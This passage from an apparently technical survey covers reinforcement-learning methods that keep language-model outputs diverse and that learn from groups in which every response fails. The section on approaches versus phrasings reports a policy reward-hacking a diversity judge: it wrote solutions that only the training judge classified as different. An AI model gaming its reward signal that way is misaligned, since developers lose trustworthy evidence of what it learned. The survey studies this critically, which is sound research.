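| Nonsense | 0.2 | 1 | −0.46 | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.22 | −1.46 |

At λ = 2, adding the scores makes the nonsense more probable and the common joke less probable. This happens whenever λ exceeds about 1.5. Multiplying the scores favours the rare joke and still suppresses the nonsense, because a quality score close to zero keeps the product small even when the diversity score is high. If the quality score comes from a pass-or-fail check, the product is exactly zero for every response that fails.

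A learned reward weakens this protection. Adding 10 to every quality score doesn't change the preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model, but it raises the products to 5.4 for each copy of the common joke and 10.2 for the nonsense. Heavy duplication can also put the nonsense ahead of the joke, even with the original scores. If seven of eight responses tell the common joke, each copy's product is 0.11, compared with 0.20 for the nonsense.

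Multiplying reward by diversity can also rank whole policies badly, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. In their example, two answers have a reward of 1 and a third has 0. If any two different answers count as fully different, a policy that gives all three equal probability has an average product of 0.44, although a third of its answers are wrong. A policy that splits 90/10 between the two good answers is always right but averages only 0.18. The best policy is still an even split between the good answers, so the problem is the route training may take to reach it.

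For image generators, *GARDO* multiplies only positive advantages by diversity and leaves negative ones unchanged, so a below-average image gains nothing from being unusual. Another option is to add the diversity score only to responses above a quality threshold, as in the last column of the table, where the threshold is 0.5. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) does this with a diversity reward that covers genre, style and tone, among other things. Stories below the threshold keep their ordinary quality score, so early in training the model mostly learns to write better stories, and variety starts to affect the reward later.

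With a threshold, a small error in the quality score can greatly change the reward. At λ = 2, a response that scores 0.51 can receive two points more than one that scores 0.49, and few reward models are that precise. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, at least adapts the threshold to each prompt by scoring five responses from the reference policy. It also puts one of six role numbers in the prompt and rewards each role's response for its distance from the nearest other response. Without a role number, the model gives a single ordinary answer, which suits factual questions. When asked for a shade of blue, the trained Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades in 100 responses, up from 18, though some of the gain may come from the role numbers themselves.

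### Choosing the training pairs

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, leave the reward alone and change which responses the model learns from. Standard DPO on a model's own responses usually pairs the one with the highest score and the one with the lowest. Their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. The model samples a pool of responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
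2. Responses whose scores lie within ρ percent of the top of the score range form the chosen set, and those within ρ percent of the bottom form the rejected set.
3. DivPO pairs the most unusual response in the chosen set with the most common one in the rejected set, and trains on the pair with the DPO loss.

In the joke example, scores range from 0.2 to 0.8, so at ρ = 25% the chosen set contains every response that scores at least 0.65. DivPO prefers the rare joke to the nonsense, while DPO would prefer a copy of the common joke. A response can count as "unusual" if it has a low probability under the policy, if it uses rare words, or if another language model picks it out.

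DivPO can't choose an unusual response with a low score, but it seldom rejects one either, because it rejects the most common low-scoring response. Differential smoothing, in the previous section, instead penalises rare errors the most. Because ρ is relative to the range of scores, DivPO still rejects a response when every response to a prompt is good.

Lanchantin and colleagues first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a birthplace and a job. An automatic format check determined the reward. More than 10% of the starting model's answers used the name Astrid. Over 10,000 samples, the ratio of distinct values to valid answers, averaged over the three attributes, was 24% for the starting model, 9% after online DPO and 54% after online DivPO. This is an easy case because all valid answers are equally good, so varying them does not lower the reward.

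In a second task, the model had to list five words for a story with a given title, and a learned reward model, ArmoRM, scored the lists. At ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists contained 74.6% more distinct words than DPO's, and their average reward was 6.4% lower. The untrained Llama model then turned each list into a one-paragraph story, with 16 stories per title.

| Model that chose the five words | Different words | Reward |
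|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.1528 |

DivPO recovers the variety that DPO removes, but its reward is lower, and no setting beat the starting model on both measures. Counting words is also a weak test of whether the plots differ.

*Forty Shades of Blue* reports a higher embedding distance for MoDA than for its strongest DivPO baseline (0.48 against 0.27) and better scores on general tests. However, MoDA trains on embedding distance, so the distance comparison favours it.

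### A learned classifier of meaning

DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiplies each response's quality score by its diversity score. A classifier trained on human labels predicts whether two responses mean essentially the same thing. A response's diversity score is the share of the other responses that the classifier classifies as different from it. DARLING then uses GRPO with the product as the reward, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

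The main experiment used a reward model trained on preferences and 10,000 real chat prompts, with eight responses to each. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments. "Distinct answers" is the number of different answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

| Training | Win rate, general chat (AlpacaEval) | Win rate, creative writing (ArenaHard) | Distinct answers |
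|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality plus diversity | 53.2% | 69.2% | 5.23 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

GRPO lost more than half of the distinct answers, while DARLING kept them all and raised the win rates further. The gain in distinct answers comes from the diversity score, but much of the gain in quality comes from no longer dividing by the standard deviation, a step that amplifies noise in a reward model's scores. That change alone accounts for about 60% of DARLING's lead in quality over GRPO on general chat and nearly all of it on creative writing.

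Adding the scores did almost as well as multiplying them, after both were put on the same scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. An added term can therefore work, but the developer has to get its scale right.

DARLING's classifier learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's own classifier, so the count of distinct answers is not independent evidence. One printed example also shows a drawback that the count doesn't measure. A user asks for one shop that sells leather wallets, with no reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each time with a long justification.

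DARLING also improved results on competition mathematics, where answers were checked automatically. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it beat GRPO by 3.5 points on pass@1 and 7.6 points on pass@128. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points. The classifier for the mathematics experiments was trained on pairs of solutions labeled by a language model.

### Pairwise judgements with an added diversity term

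Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, again add the scores, but base the quality score on comparisons. Their method, PPR-GDE, splits the response group into pairs and has a language-model judge pick the better response in each. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the method drops pairs on which the verdicts conflict. The loser gets −γ, and the winner gets γ multiplied by the length of the shortest winner divided by its own length, so longer winners get smaller rewards.

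The diversity score measures how far a response's embedding lies from the average embedding of its subgroup. The most distant response gets 1 and the least distant gets 0. If the distances are nearly equal, every response gets 0. The method adds this score, weighted by λ, to the reward and then computes advantages as GRPO does.

Pairwise comparisons keep the quality score on a fixed scale. The gap between a winner's and a loser's pairwise rewards is always more than γ, and a loser with the highest diversity score can overtake a winner with the lowest only if λ exceeds that gap. Scores given to single responses have no guaranteed minimum gap. They may cluster near the top of the scale as the policy improves, and diversity then has more influence at the same λ.

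The experiments covered role-playing, in which the model answers as a given character. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, where "clusters" is the average number of clusters that the responses' embeddings form.

| Training | Character's style | General response quality | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.28 |
| PPO | 4.71 | 2.74 | 1.54 |
| GRPO | 4.88 | 2.51 | 1.98 |
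| Pairwise reward only | 4.97 | 2.81 | 1.84 |
| PPR-GDE | 4.99 | 2.60 | 2.27 |
| Single scores plus diversity | 4.22 | 2.72 | 7.67 |

PPR-GDE produced 15% more clusters than GRPO here, and 26% and 47% more with two smaller models, but each time it produced far fewer than the starting model. The diversity term also lowered general response quality from 2.81 to 2.60. In the last row, Cao and colleagues replaced the comparisons with single scores, and the diversity term dominated. The model then produced more than twice as many clusters as before training and lost most of its gain in role-playing.

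### New approaches or new phrasings

These scores all depend on an imperfect measure of difference, and a policy can raise its score without learning a new approach. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

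People judged 80 pairs of solutions by this definition, and two annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs. N-gram and embedding distances often didn't match the human judgments. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as restated conditions and answer formatting, even when their approaches differ. Light rewording could also make the measured distance between two solutions with the same approach larger than that between two with different approaches. GPT-5.2's judgments matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, so Lee and colleagues used it to count approaches at a larger scale.

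They then trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and with two RLVR methods that reward diversity. DQO uses a determinant to reward spread among embeddings, as a later section explains. DIVER rewards either differences in text or the use of different equations. The table gives the expected number of approaches among 16 correct solutions.

| Training | Pass@32, 3B model | Approaches, 3B model | Approaches, 7B model |
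|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 64.4% | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| DQO | 63.9% | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| DIVER, text | 65.9% | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 66.7% | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every method reduced the number of approaches, and with the larger model the diversity rewards left fewer approaches than plain GRPO did. DIVER's text measure still rose during training, but 80.6% of that rise came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. Pass@32 improved in the same runs even though the number of approaches fell, so DARLING's gains in pass@128 don't show that it preserved approaches.

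The loss of approaches matters in practice. When Lee and colleagues held the number of solutions fixed and varied only how many approaches the solutions covered, sets with more approaches did better under majority voting, selection by a scoring model and pass@k.

Rewarding the number of approaches directly also failed. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge sorted the correct solutions by approach during training, and solutions in smaller clusters got a larger reward. By GPT-5.2's count, the 3B model ended with 1.43 to 1.50 approaches, fewer than the 1.79 under GRPO. In one run, the policy learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge classified as different, so the Qwen judge's count fell by 18% while GPT-5.2's fell by 38%.

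This is reward hacking of the diversity score. DARLING's classifier could be vulnerable to it too, and testing that would require a second judge that was trained on different labels and not used in DARLING's training. However, the evidence against judge rewards comes from one small model trained on mathematics, and a classifier of chat responses may be harder or easier to exploit.

### Measuring and replaying solution modes

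d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, avoid judges by choosing tasks in which a program can identify the solution as well as check it. Their benchmark, ModeBench, covers graph colouring, Countdown, Python code, algebra and a task about choosing ingredients. Two colourings of a graph are different modes if they are different valid answers, while in algebra a mode is a particular series of steps.

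They measure variety as the chance that two correct responses use different modes:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct responses that use mode c, and PCMD stands for pairwise correct-mode diversity. Counting the correct modes in a sample would mix variety with accuracy. Suppose one policy is right 10% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between two modes, while another is always right but uses one mode 99% of the time. Eight samples contain an average of 0.67 different correct modes from the first policy and 1.08 from the second, but PCMD is 0.50 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

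Training Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms on the five tasks lowered PCMD in 14 of 15 comparisons. On Python, the starting model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way, and after training with Dr. GRPO the number fell to as few as 22. Large commercial models' answers also varied little. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each without an error, but gave only 1.16 different colourings per problem on average. Its developer hasn't published the full training recipe, so this doesn't show that RLVR was the cause.

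The proposed remedy, Re:Max, trains the policy on its own past correct responses instead of rewarding difference. The first time the policy finds a new correct mode for a training problem, Re:Max stores that response. Alongside the usual update on fresh samples, it trains the policy to reproduce the stored responses, weighting each mode equally, however often the policy has found it. This counters the self-reinforcement described earlier.

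With Qwen2.5-0.5B, Re:Max raised pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and nearly doubled the effective number of modes. Averaged over the five tasks, it also beat several methods that reshape the reward, including UCPO from the previous section. Re:Max draws no extra samples but performs an extra update on up to 16 stored responses per problem. A version that replayed modes in proportion to how often the policy had found them, instead of equally, was about as accurate but less varied. A stronger KL penalty could preserve as much variety as Re:Max, usually with lower accuracy, though the penalty did better on Python and the ingredients task.

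Replay can only preserve modes that the policy has found, and d'Aliberti and colleagues note that having more modes does not show that the additional ones are worth having. For chat, a developer would also need a classifier to group responses into modes and a reward threshold for choosing which to store. If the reward model overrated a bad response, that response would stay in the store, and the policy would train on it as often as on the good ones.

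## Learning when every response in a group fails

Re:Max can replay a solution only after the policy has found it. On a hard problem, every response in the group may fail. With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO then gives every response an advantage of zero because the rewards are equal, so the policy learns nothing from them. A KL penalty still applies, but it only pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

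GRPO also provides no learning signal when every response succeeds, but this matters less because the policy can already answer the prompt. A new approach would help most on prompts that produce an *all-negative response group*, in which every response fails.

### How often every response fails

If each response succeeds with probability p, all G responses in a group fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. At a 5% success rate, 66% of groups of eight fail entirely.

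| Success rate | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% | ≈ 0 |

In a real training set, some problems are much harder than others. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that, for a given average success rate, this spread in difficulty can only increase the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. For example, with four responses per group and an average success rate of 25%, every response fails in 32% of groups if the policy has the same chance of solving each problem, but in 75% of groups if it always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest.

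Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one run, they logged 800 groups of four responses. All four responses failed in 54.75% of the groups, and all four succeeded in 14.5%. They call the resulting lack of updates *gradient starvation*.

Larger groups help, but not enough on harder problems. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition-style mathematics with groups of 16 responses. Every response failed in nearly 45% of the groups early in training, and in about 35% at the end.

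In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report a share above 35% in training runs with two smaller models. They also compared two versions of GRPO across training checkpoints and found that the relative test score tended to be lower when the share of unsolved problems was higher (correlation −0.86). A better model leaves fewer problems unsolved anyway, so this correlation doesn't show that all-negative groups hold training back.

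### Skipping prompts or sampling more

A developer can replace all-negative groups with groups whose rewards differ. DAPO, a GRPO variant that Nie and colleagues describe, drops every group whose rewards are all equal and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Every group in the batch then contributes to the update, but the policy still learns nothing from problems it can't solve. Generating the discarded responses also takes time. If 35% of prompts produce no success, filling a batch takes about 1.5 times as many prompts.

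Zhang and colleagues instead draw more samples for prompts whose first responses all fail. Their method, Adaptive Efficient Rollout Optimization (AERO), has an average budget of 16 responses per prompt but draws only eight at first. If all eight fail, it draws two more at a time until one succeeds or the shared budget runs out. This raised the share of prompts with at least one success by 26%. Extra samples help with hard problems that the model can sometimes solve. After eight failures, eight more attempts have a 34% chance of producing a success if the model's success rate is 5%, but only a 0.8% chance if it is 0.1%.

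With the same sampling budget, AERO used 47–48% less compute than GRPO and matched or exceeded its pass@8. Most of the saving comes from training on fewer responses, about 4.6 per prompt instead of 16. For a rescued prompt, AERO trains on the one success and a single failure.

Stopping at the first success favours the approach the policy already uses most. If one correct method has a probability of 4% and another has 1%, the first success uses the more common method 80% of the time, and only that response gets a positive advantage. AERO lets the policy learn from more problems, but it doesn't protect rare approaches to any one of them.

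### Partial credit up to the first error

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Policy Optimization*, give failed responses partial credit so that their rewards differ. A later version of the paper calls the method Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization (SGPO). A judge model, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, reads a failed solution sentence by sentence, with a correct solution for comparison, and finds the first clear mistake. The score s is the share of the response that comes before this mistake. An S-shaped curve with slope a and threshold c turns the score into a reward:

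r = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (s − c)))

(The 2025 version prints the exponent with the opposite sign, which would give the highest rewards to the earliest mistakes.) With a slope of 10 and a threshold of 0.5, four wrong answers might receive these rewards and advantages:

| Share before the first mistake | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.007 | −0.82 |
| 20% | 0.047 | −0.72 |
| 40% | 0.269 | −0.13 |
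| 80% | 0.953 | +1.67 |

The best of these wrong answers gets almost the same advantage as a single correct answer in a group of four, which gets +1.73. GRPO applies the advantage to every token, so the update reinforces the good early steps along with the mistake and the wrong final answer. The policy may later reach the correct answer from those early steps, but it may also repeat the mistake.

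Chen and colleagues chose the curve partly so that small differences between early mistakes would matter little. This works in the table, where the first two responses have similar advantages. It fails when all the mistakes come early, because GRPO then divides by a tiny standard deviation. If three responses go wrong immediately and the fourth goes wrong after 5% of its length, the first three each get a reward of 0.007 and the fourth gets 0.011, but the fourth's advantage is +1.73.

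Chen and colleagues also analyse a problem with two steps and two choices at each step. They prove that, at every iteration, the policy learns the correct first step faster with partial credit than with GRPO. Their proof that partial credit also leads the policy to get both steps right more often applies only once the policy gets the second step right more than 97% of the time.

The main experiments trained four models on about 1,000 competition problems and used the judge only in the first three epochs, for groups in which every response failed. Averaged over nine mathematics benchmarks, partial credit scored 0.7 to 1.7 points higher than GRPO. These were the best results after tuning, and partial credit did worse than GRPO on some benchmarks. For example, the Llama model scored about three points lower on each of two AIME competitions.

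A separate experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only on groups in which every response was wrong. The model improved from 64.2% to 69.5% on AMC 2023 and from 17.1% to 20.4% on AIME 2024, but dropped slightly on MATH500. Failed responses are therefore useful for training, at least when a stronger model can identify their errors.

Some of that information may reflect the length limit rather than mistakes. A correct solution counts as a failure when the limit cuts it off, but it still earns a reward of 0.99 because the judge finds no error. Chen and colleagues say this happened more often with their stronger models, whose responses averaged 6,000 tokens under a limit of 8,192. Part of the improvement may therefore come from giving credit to correct solutions that were cut off, which a longer limit would also do.

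The evidence on diversity is mixed. With 16 attempts at each of 209 problems, the model trained with partial credit solved ten that the GRPO model missed and missed one that the GRPO model solved. But its policy entropy fell faster than under GRPO, which Chen and colleagues interpret as faster convergence. When they say that their method introduces "response diversity", they mean that failed responses get different rewards. They didn't measure whether the policy used more approaches.

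### An imaginary perfect response

*NGRPO* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a judge by adding an imaginary response with the maximum reward to each group. Only this response's reward enters the calculation. When all eight responses in a group fail, the nine rewards have a mean of 1/9 and a standard deviation of 0.314, so each real response gets an advantage of −0.35. In general, the advantage for a group of G failed responses is −1/√G, which gives −0.5 for groups of four and −0.25 for groups of 16.

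The imaginary response also changes groups that contain some successes. With one success among eight responses, the advantage of the success falls from +2.65 to +1.87, and that of each failure from −0.38 to −0.53. The eight advantages now sum to a negative number, so training lowers the probability of the sampled responses more than it raises it. To keep training stable, NGRPO clips decreases in a token's probability more tightly than increases. Further change stops improving the objective once the probability has fallen by 16% or risen by 24%.

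Nan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs and compared NGRPO with several other methods. One of these, "fixed advantages", gives every correct response an advantage of +0.1 and every wrong response an advantage of −1.

| Training | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC, pass@1 | AMC, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.0% | 53.3% | 59.9% | 95.0% |
| DAPO | 10.0% | 53.3% | 59.7% | 97.5% |
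| Fixed advantages | 9.3% | 50.0% | 62.1% | 100% |
| NGRPO | 10.9% | 60.0% | 61.7% | 100% |

The lead in pass@256 on AIME 2025 is two problems out of 30. Nan and colleagues also report a score that summarizes pass@1 through pass@256. On AIME 2025, this score was 28.3 for GRPO, 30.5 for NGRPO without all-negative groups, and 31.3 for full NGRPO. The new clipping and the changed advantages in mixed groups therefore account for about three quarters of the improvement on AIME 2025, and about two thirds on AMC.

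During training, the entropy of NGRPO's policy fell at first and then rose, while under GRPO and DAPO it kept falling. This is consistent with the negative total, which moves probability from the sampled responses to others.

### Fixed baselines and negative reinforcement

The simplest remedy is to stop comparing responses with the group's average. Nie and colleagues give each correct response an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so every response in a group of eight failures gets −1.

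A related method, *negative reinforcement*, trains only on the failures. Feng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zhu and colleagues in which wrong answers get a reward of −1 and correct answers get 0. The method did better than the paper's baselines on pass@k for large k.

This is surprising because penalising failures by 1 and rewarding successes by 1 produce the same average update when the policy trains on fresh samples, since the two rewards differ only by a constant. But sampling noise affects the two updates differently. Rewarding successes favours whichever correct response training happens to sample, which can upset the balance among correct responses, while penalising failures mostly disturbs the balance among wrong ones. Random drift among correct responses should therefore be slower with the penalty, which probably explains part of the benefit at large k.

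Nie and colleagues prove that penalising groups in which every response fails raises, on average, the chance that at least one response in a group succeeds. But the effect is weak on the hardest problems. In a simple model with one adjustable score that divides probability between correct and wrong answers, the average push towards correct answers is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. When p is 0.1%, this is about 0.001, but every failure still gets a penalty of 1, so nearly all of the update is noise. When the policy never succeeds, every response gets −1, and Huang, Yan and colleagues' theorem on random drift then implies that expected entropy falls.

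Nie and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with the fixed baseline for 200 steps, and it didn't improve. Nan and colleagues found that training with fixed advantages could collapse, with a sudden rise in wrong answers, and that it became less stable as the penalty for failures grew relative to the reward for successes.

Nie and colleagues' main results come from Qwen3.5-9B, and most are averages over five or seven runs. The MATH-500 row shows how the same GSM8K-trained models perform on harder problems, averaged over three runs.

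| Test | Group mean as baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, trained with groups of 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| GSM8K, trained with groups of 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |
| MATH-500, trained with groups of 8 | 32.3% | 29.3% |

The 45-point lead in the first row probably overstates how much mathematics the model learned. The starting model scored 25.5% on the main test, but 81.4% on a subset of the same problems when Nie and colleagues sampled its answers at random and allowed up to 512 tokens. It could evidently solve most of the problems already, so many of its failures in the main test may have come from the answer format or a length limit. In the second test, the fixed baseline led the group mean by 7.9 points, 93.2% to 85.3%.

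A fixed baseline can also reduce diversity. When every response in a group is correct, each gets +1, so the policy keeps training on problems it has already mastered, whereas GRPO skips them. The overtraining study described earlier found that updates on frequently solved problems lowered pass@256.

### Running baselines

Xu and Ding's Single-stream Policy Optimization (2025), which both Nie and colleagues and Feng and colleagues cite, keeps a running estimate of the policy's success on each prompt. It compares a new response with this estimate, so it doesn't need a group at all. If the estimate is 10%, a failure scores 0.1 below the baseline and a success 0.9 above it. On a problem that the policy never solves, the estimate approaches zero and the penalty fades, whereas a fixed baseline would keep penalising every attempt. (A later section covers baselines kept separately for each user group.)

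AERO uses a similar idea for prompts that still have no success after extra sampling. It estimates the success rate as

(successes + 1) / (responses + 2)

The estimated success rate is 0.1 after eight failures in eight attempts and 0.9 after eight successes, so each failure falls slightly below the baseline and each success slightly above it. Zhang and colleagues then train on only about four of the responses.

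### Penalising confident mistakes

Feng and colleagues also want to learn from failures without a judge, but they penalise some failures more than others. Their method, Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples (LENS), treats the policy as if it were a reward model. If a prompt has n correct answers, an ideal policy that spreads its probability evenly gives each of them 1/n, a value that Feng and colleagues call D. Dividing a response's probability by D then gives an estimate of the chance that it is correct. Fitting these estimates to the observed successes and failures leaves the reward for a correct answer at 1 and gives a wrong answer the reward

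−π(y) / (D − π(y))

The penalty grows quickly as the policy becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

The practical version makes several changes. The probability of a whole response depends mostly on its length, so LENS uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. In an all-negative group, D can't be estimated from the correct answers, so LENS sets it to twice the highest confidence in the group. It then divides the penalties by the group size, subtracts their mean and gives the result a weight of 0.25. For four wrong answers, this might look as follows:

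| Average token probability | Reward | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.250 | −0.017 |
| 0.8 | −0.200 | −0.004 |
| 0.7 | −0.159 | +0.006 |
| 0.6 | −0.125 | +0.015 |

Because LENS subtracts the mean, it makes the two least confident wrong answers more probable. Without this step, the update would make all four less probable, as the original formula was meant to do. These advantages are about a hundred times smaller than the advantage of a lone correct answer, so one update can do little harm or good.

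LENS outperformed GRPO on the MATH benchmark in results averaged over two runs. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pass@1 rose from 54.1% to 56.6% and pass@16 from 72.7% to 75.3%. With Qwen-2.5-3B, pass@1 rose by 1.5 points and pass@16 by 1.8. The improvements were larger on the harder problems, where all-negative groups are most common. Since pass@16 rose by about as much as pass@1, the results don't show that LENS made the policy more varied as well as more accurate.

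Differential smoothing, described earlier, does the reverse and penalises rare errors the most. Both methods beat GRPO in mathematics, although the reasons given for them conflict. Gai and colleagues see no value in variety among errors, while Feng and colleagues want the policy to produce answers other than its most likely wrong one. The second view is more convincing for all-negative groups, where the most likely answer is known to be wrong and there is no correct one to reinforce.

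### Where the probability goes

These remedies treat an all-negative group differently, as the following example shows. Suppose a policy gives a common wrong answer a probability of 70%, a near miss 20%, the correct answer 5% and a nonsense answer 5%. The first error comes 20% of the way through the common answer and 80% of the way through the near miss. The group contains the common answer three times and the near miss once. The updates follow the simplified rule from the earlier GRPO example, which changes each sampled response's log-probability by a tenth of its advantage.

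| Update | Common wrong answer | Near miss | Correct answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (no change) | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Partial credit | 63.5% | 25.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| NGRPO | 67.5% | 21.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Fixed baseline | 64.9% | 22.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

All three remedies spread probability more evenly, but partial credit gives most of it to another wrong answer. The penalties help untried responses more, without distinguishing the correct answer from the nonsense. (The near miss gains even when it is penalised, because the common answer is penalised three times.)

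Over many groups, the penalties favour the correct answer, because training sometimes samples and penalises the nonsense but never penalises the correct answer. But there are countless nonsense responses, and training will never sample most of them. A policy that has lost confidence in its usual answers could therefore drift towards nonsense faster than training can remove it. A KL penalty would slow this drift, because the reference policy gives most nonsense a very low probability, but LENS trains without one and NGRPO's objective doesn't include one.

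The table also leaves out the main argument for partial credit because it treats the four responses as unrelated. In a real network, the near miss and the correct answer may share most of their steps, in which case reinforcing the near miss could also make the correct answer more likely. This depends on why the near miss failed. If it has an arithmetic slip in the last line, its method is still useful, but reinforcing a long derivation that rests on a false assumption may teach the policy to make that assumption again.

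### How much GRPO loses by ignoring failures

Ignoring all-negative groups may be one of the reasons GRPO works well. Nan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xiong and colleagues, who tested REINFORCE on reasoning tasks. REINFORCE came close to GRPO's performance when it discarded all-negative groups, but did much worse when it kept them without normalising the advantages.

The remedies' results also suggest that groups in which every response fails reduce average accuracy only modestly. Partial credit added about one point, LENS about two, and most of NGRPO's gain came from groups that contained a success. Using larger groups can remove much of the problem. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, GRPO's score on GSM8K rose from 28.4% to 81.7% when the group size doubled from four to eight, although some other settings also changed.

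Chen and colleagues argue that training only on solvable problems can make a model worse elsewhere. Under GRPO, one of their models fell from 40.6% to 36.7% on AIME 2025. With partial credit, it fell only to 38.3%. However, they stop using the judge after three epochs because they expect any problem still unsolved to be beyond the model's ability.

Average accuracy is the wrong measure for diversity, because solving a few more problems within 256 attempts may hardly affect pass@1. The study of overtraining found that training only on problems where every sampled response failed raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the starting model's. GRPO can't make these updates. The loss from skipping them is probably greatest with small groups and hard problems that the policy can solve occasionally. On problems it essentially never solves, only outside information, such as the judge's reference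 solution, is likely to help.

### When a reward model gives the scores

The experiments with these remedies all used rewards from automatic checks. In RLHF, a reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so GRPO still updates the policy when every response is bad. If four poor answers score −5.0, −5.1, −5.2 and −5.3, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update reinforces the least bad answer as strongly as it would the best of four excellent ones.

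The gap may be mostly noise, since the scores imply that judges would prefer the best of these answers to the worst only 57% of the time. If the reward model scores the best answer higher for a superficial reason, such as its length, repeated updates will concentrate the policy on one kind of bad answer. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give advantages between +0.15 and −0.15, so the update would be smaller but would still favour the same answer.

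A developer also can't identify an all-negative group from its scores alone. Only differences between scores matter under the Bradley–Terry model, so a score of −5 is meaningful only relative to other scores, such as that of a good human answer to the same prompt or, as in MoDA, those of several responses from the reference policy.

With such a comparison, a developer could adapt NGRPO. If a good answer to the prompt scored 2, adding that score to the group would change the four advantages to between −0.45 and −0.55. All four poor answers would then become less probable by similar amounts. But the probability they lose would go to untried responses, and a reward model may overrate some that an automatic check would usually fail.

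Extra sampling is also riskier. Suppose the policy can't write a good answer to a prompt and the reward model mistakenly passes 1% of its bad ones. In 16 attempts, there is a 15% chance of at least one false success. A method like AERO would stop sampling after a false success and reinforce that response. The more samples it drew on a hard prompt, the more likely this would be.

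## Eigenvalues and singular values in the update

The word "spectral" in *Spectral Policy Optimization*, the partial-credit method from the previous section, refers to the range of credit between right and wrong. The method computes no eigenvalues, even in its original 2025 version.

Other work uses eigenvalues and singular values for two unrelated purposes. The eigenvalues of a similarity matrix measure how much the responses in a group differ, so a developer can use them to compute a reward. The singular values of a weight change describe how training affected the network itself, regardless of its responses.

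### The determinant of a similarity matrix

Each response can be pictured as an arrow of length 1 whose direction comes from its embedding. The similarity of two responses is the dot product of their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity matrix of k responses has k eigenvalues, which measure how far the arrows extend along k perpendicular directions and add up to k. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and it equals the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the arrows.

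If one response repeats another, their arrows coincide and the box is flat. One eigenvalue is then zero, so the product is zero no matter how different the other responses are. The table compares two sets of three responses.

| | Three different responses | Two near-copies and a third response |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise similarities | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.95, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Eigenvalues | 1.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.97, 0.98, 0.05 |
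| Determinant | 0.972 | 0.0965 |
| Average distance | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The near-copy reduces the average distance by about a third but the determinant by a factor of ten. The average distance can also be the same with or without duplicates, as in the earlier example of two sets of four responses. The determinant is 0 for the set with duplicates and 0.59 for the set without.

A *determinantal point process* turns this into a probability distribution over sets, in which the chance of drawing a set is proportional to the determinant of its similarity matrix. Physicists first used such processes to model particles that repel each other. Here, similar responses are less likely to be drawn together, so a pair with a similarity of 0.1 is about ten times as likely as a pair with a similarity of 0.95.

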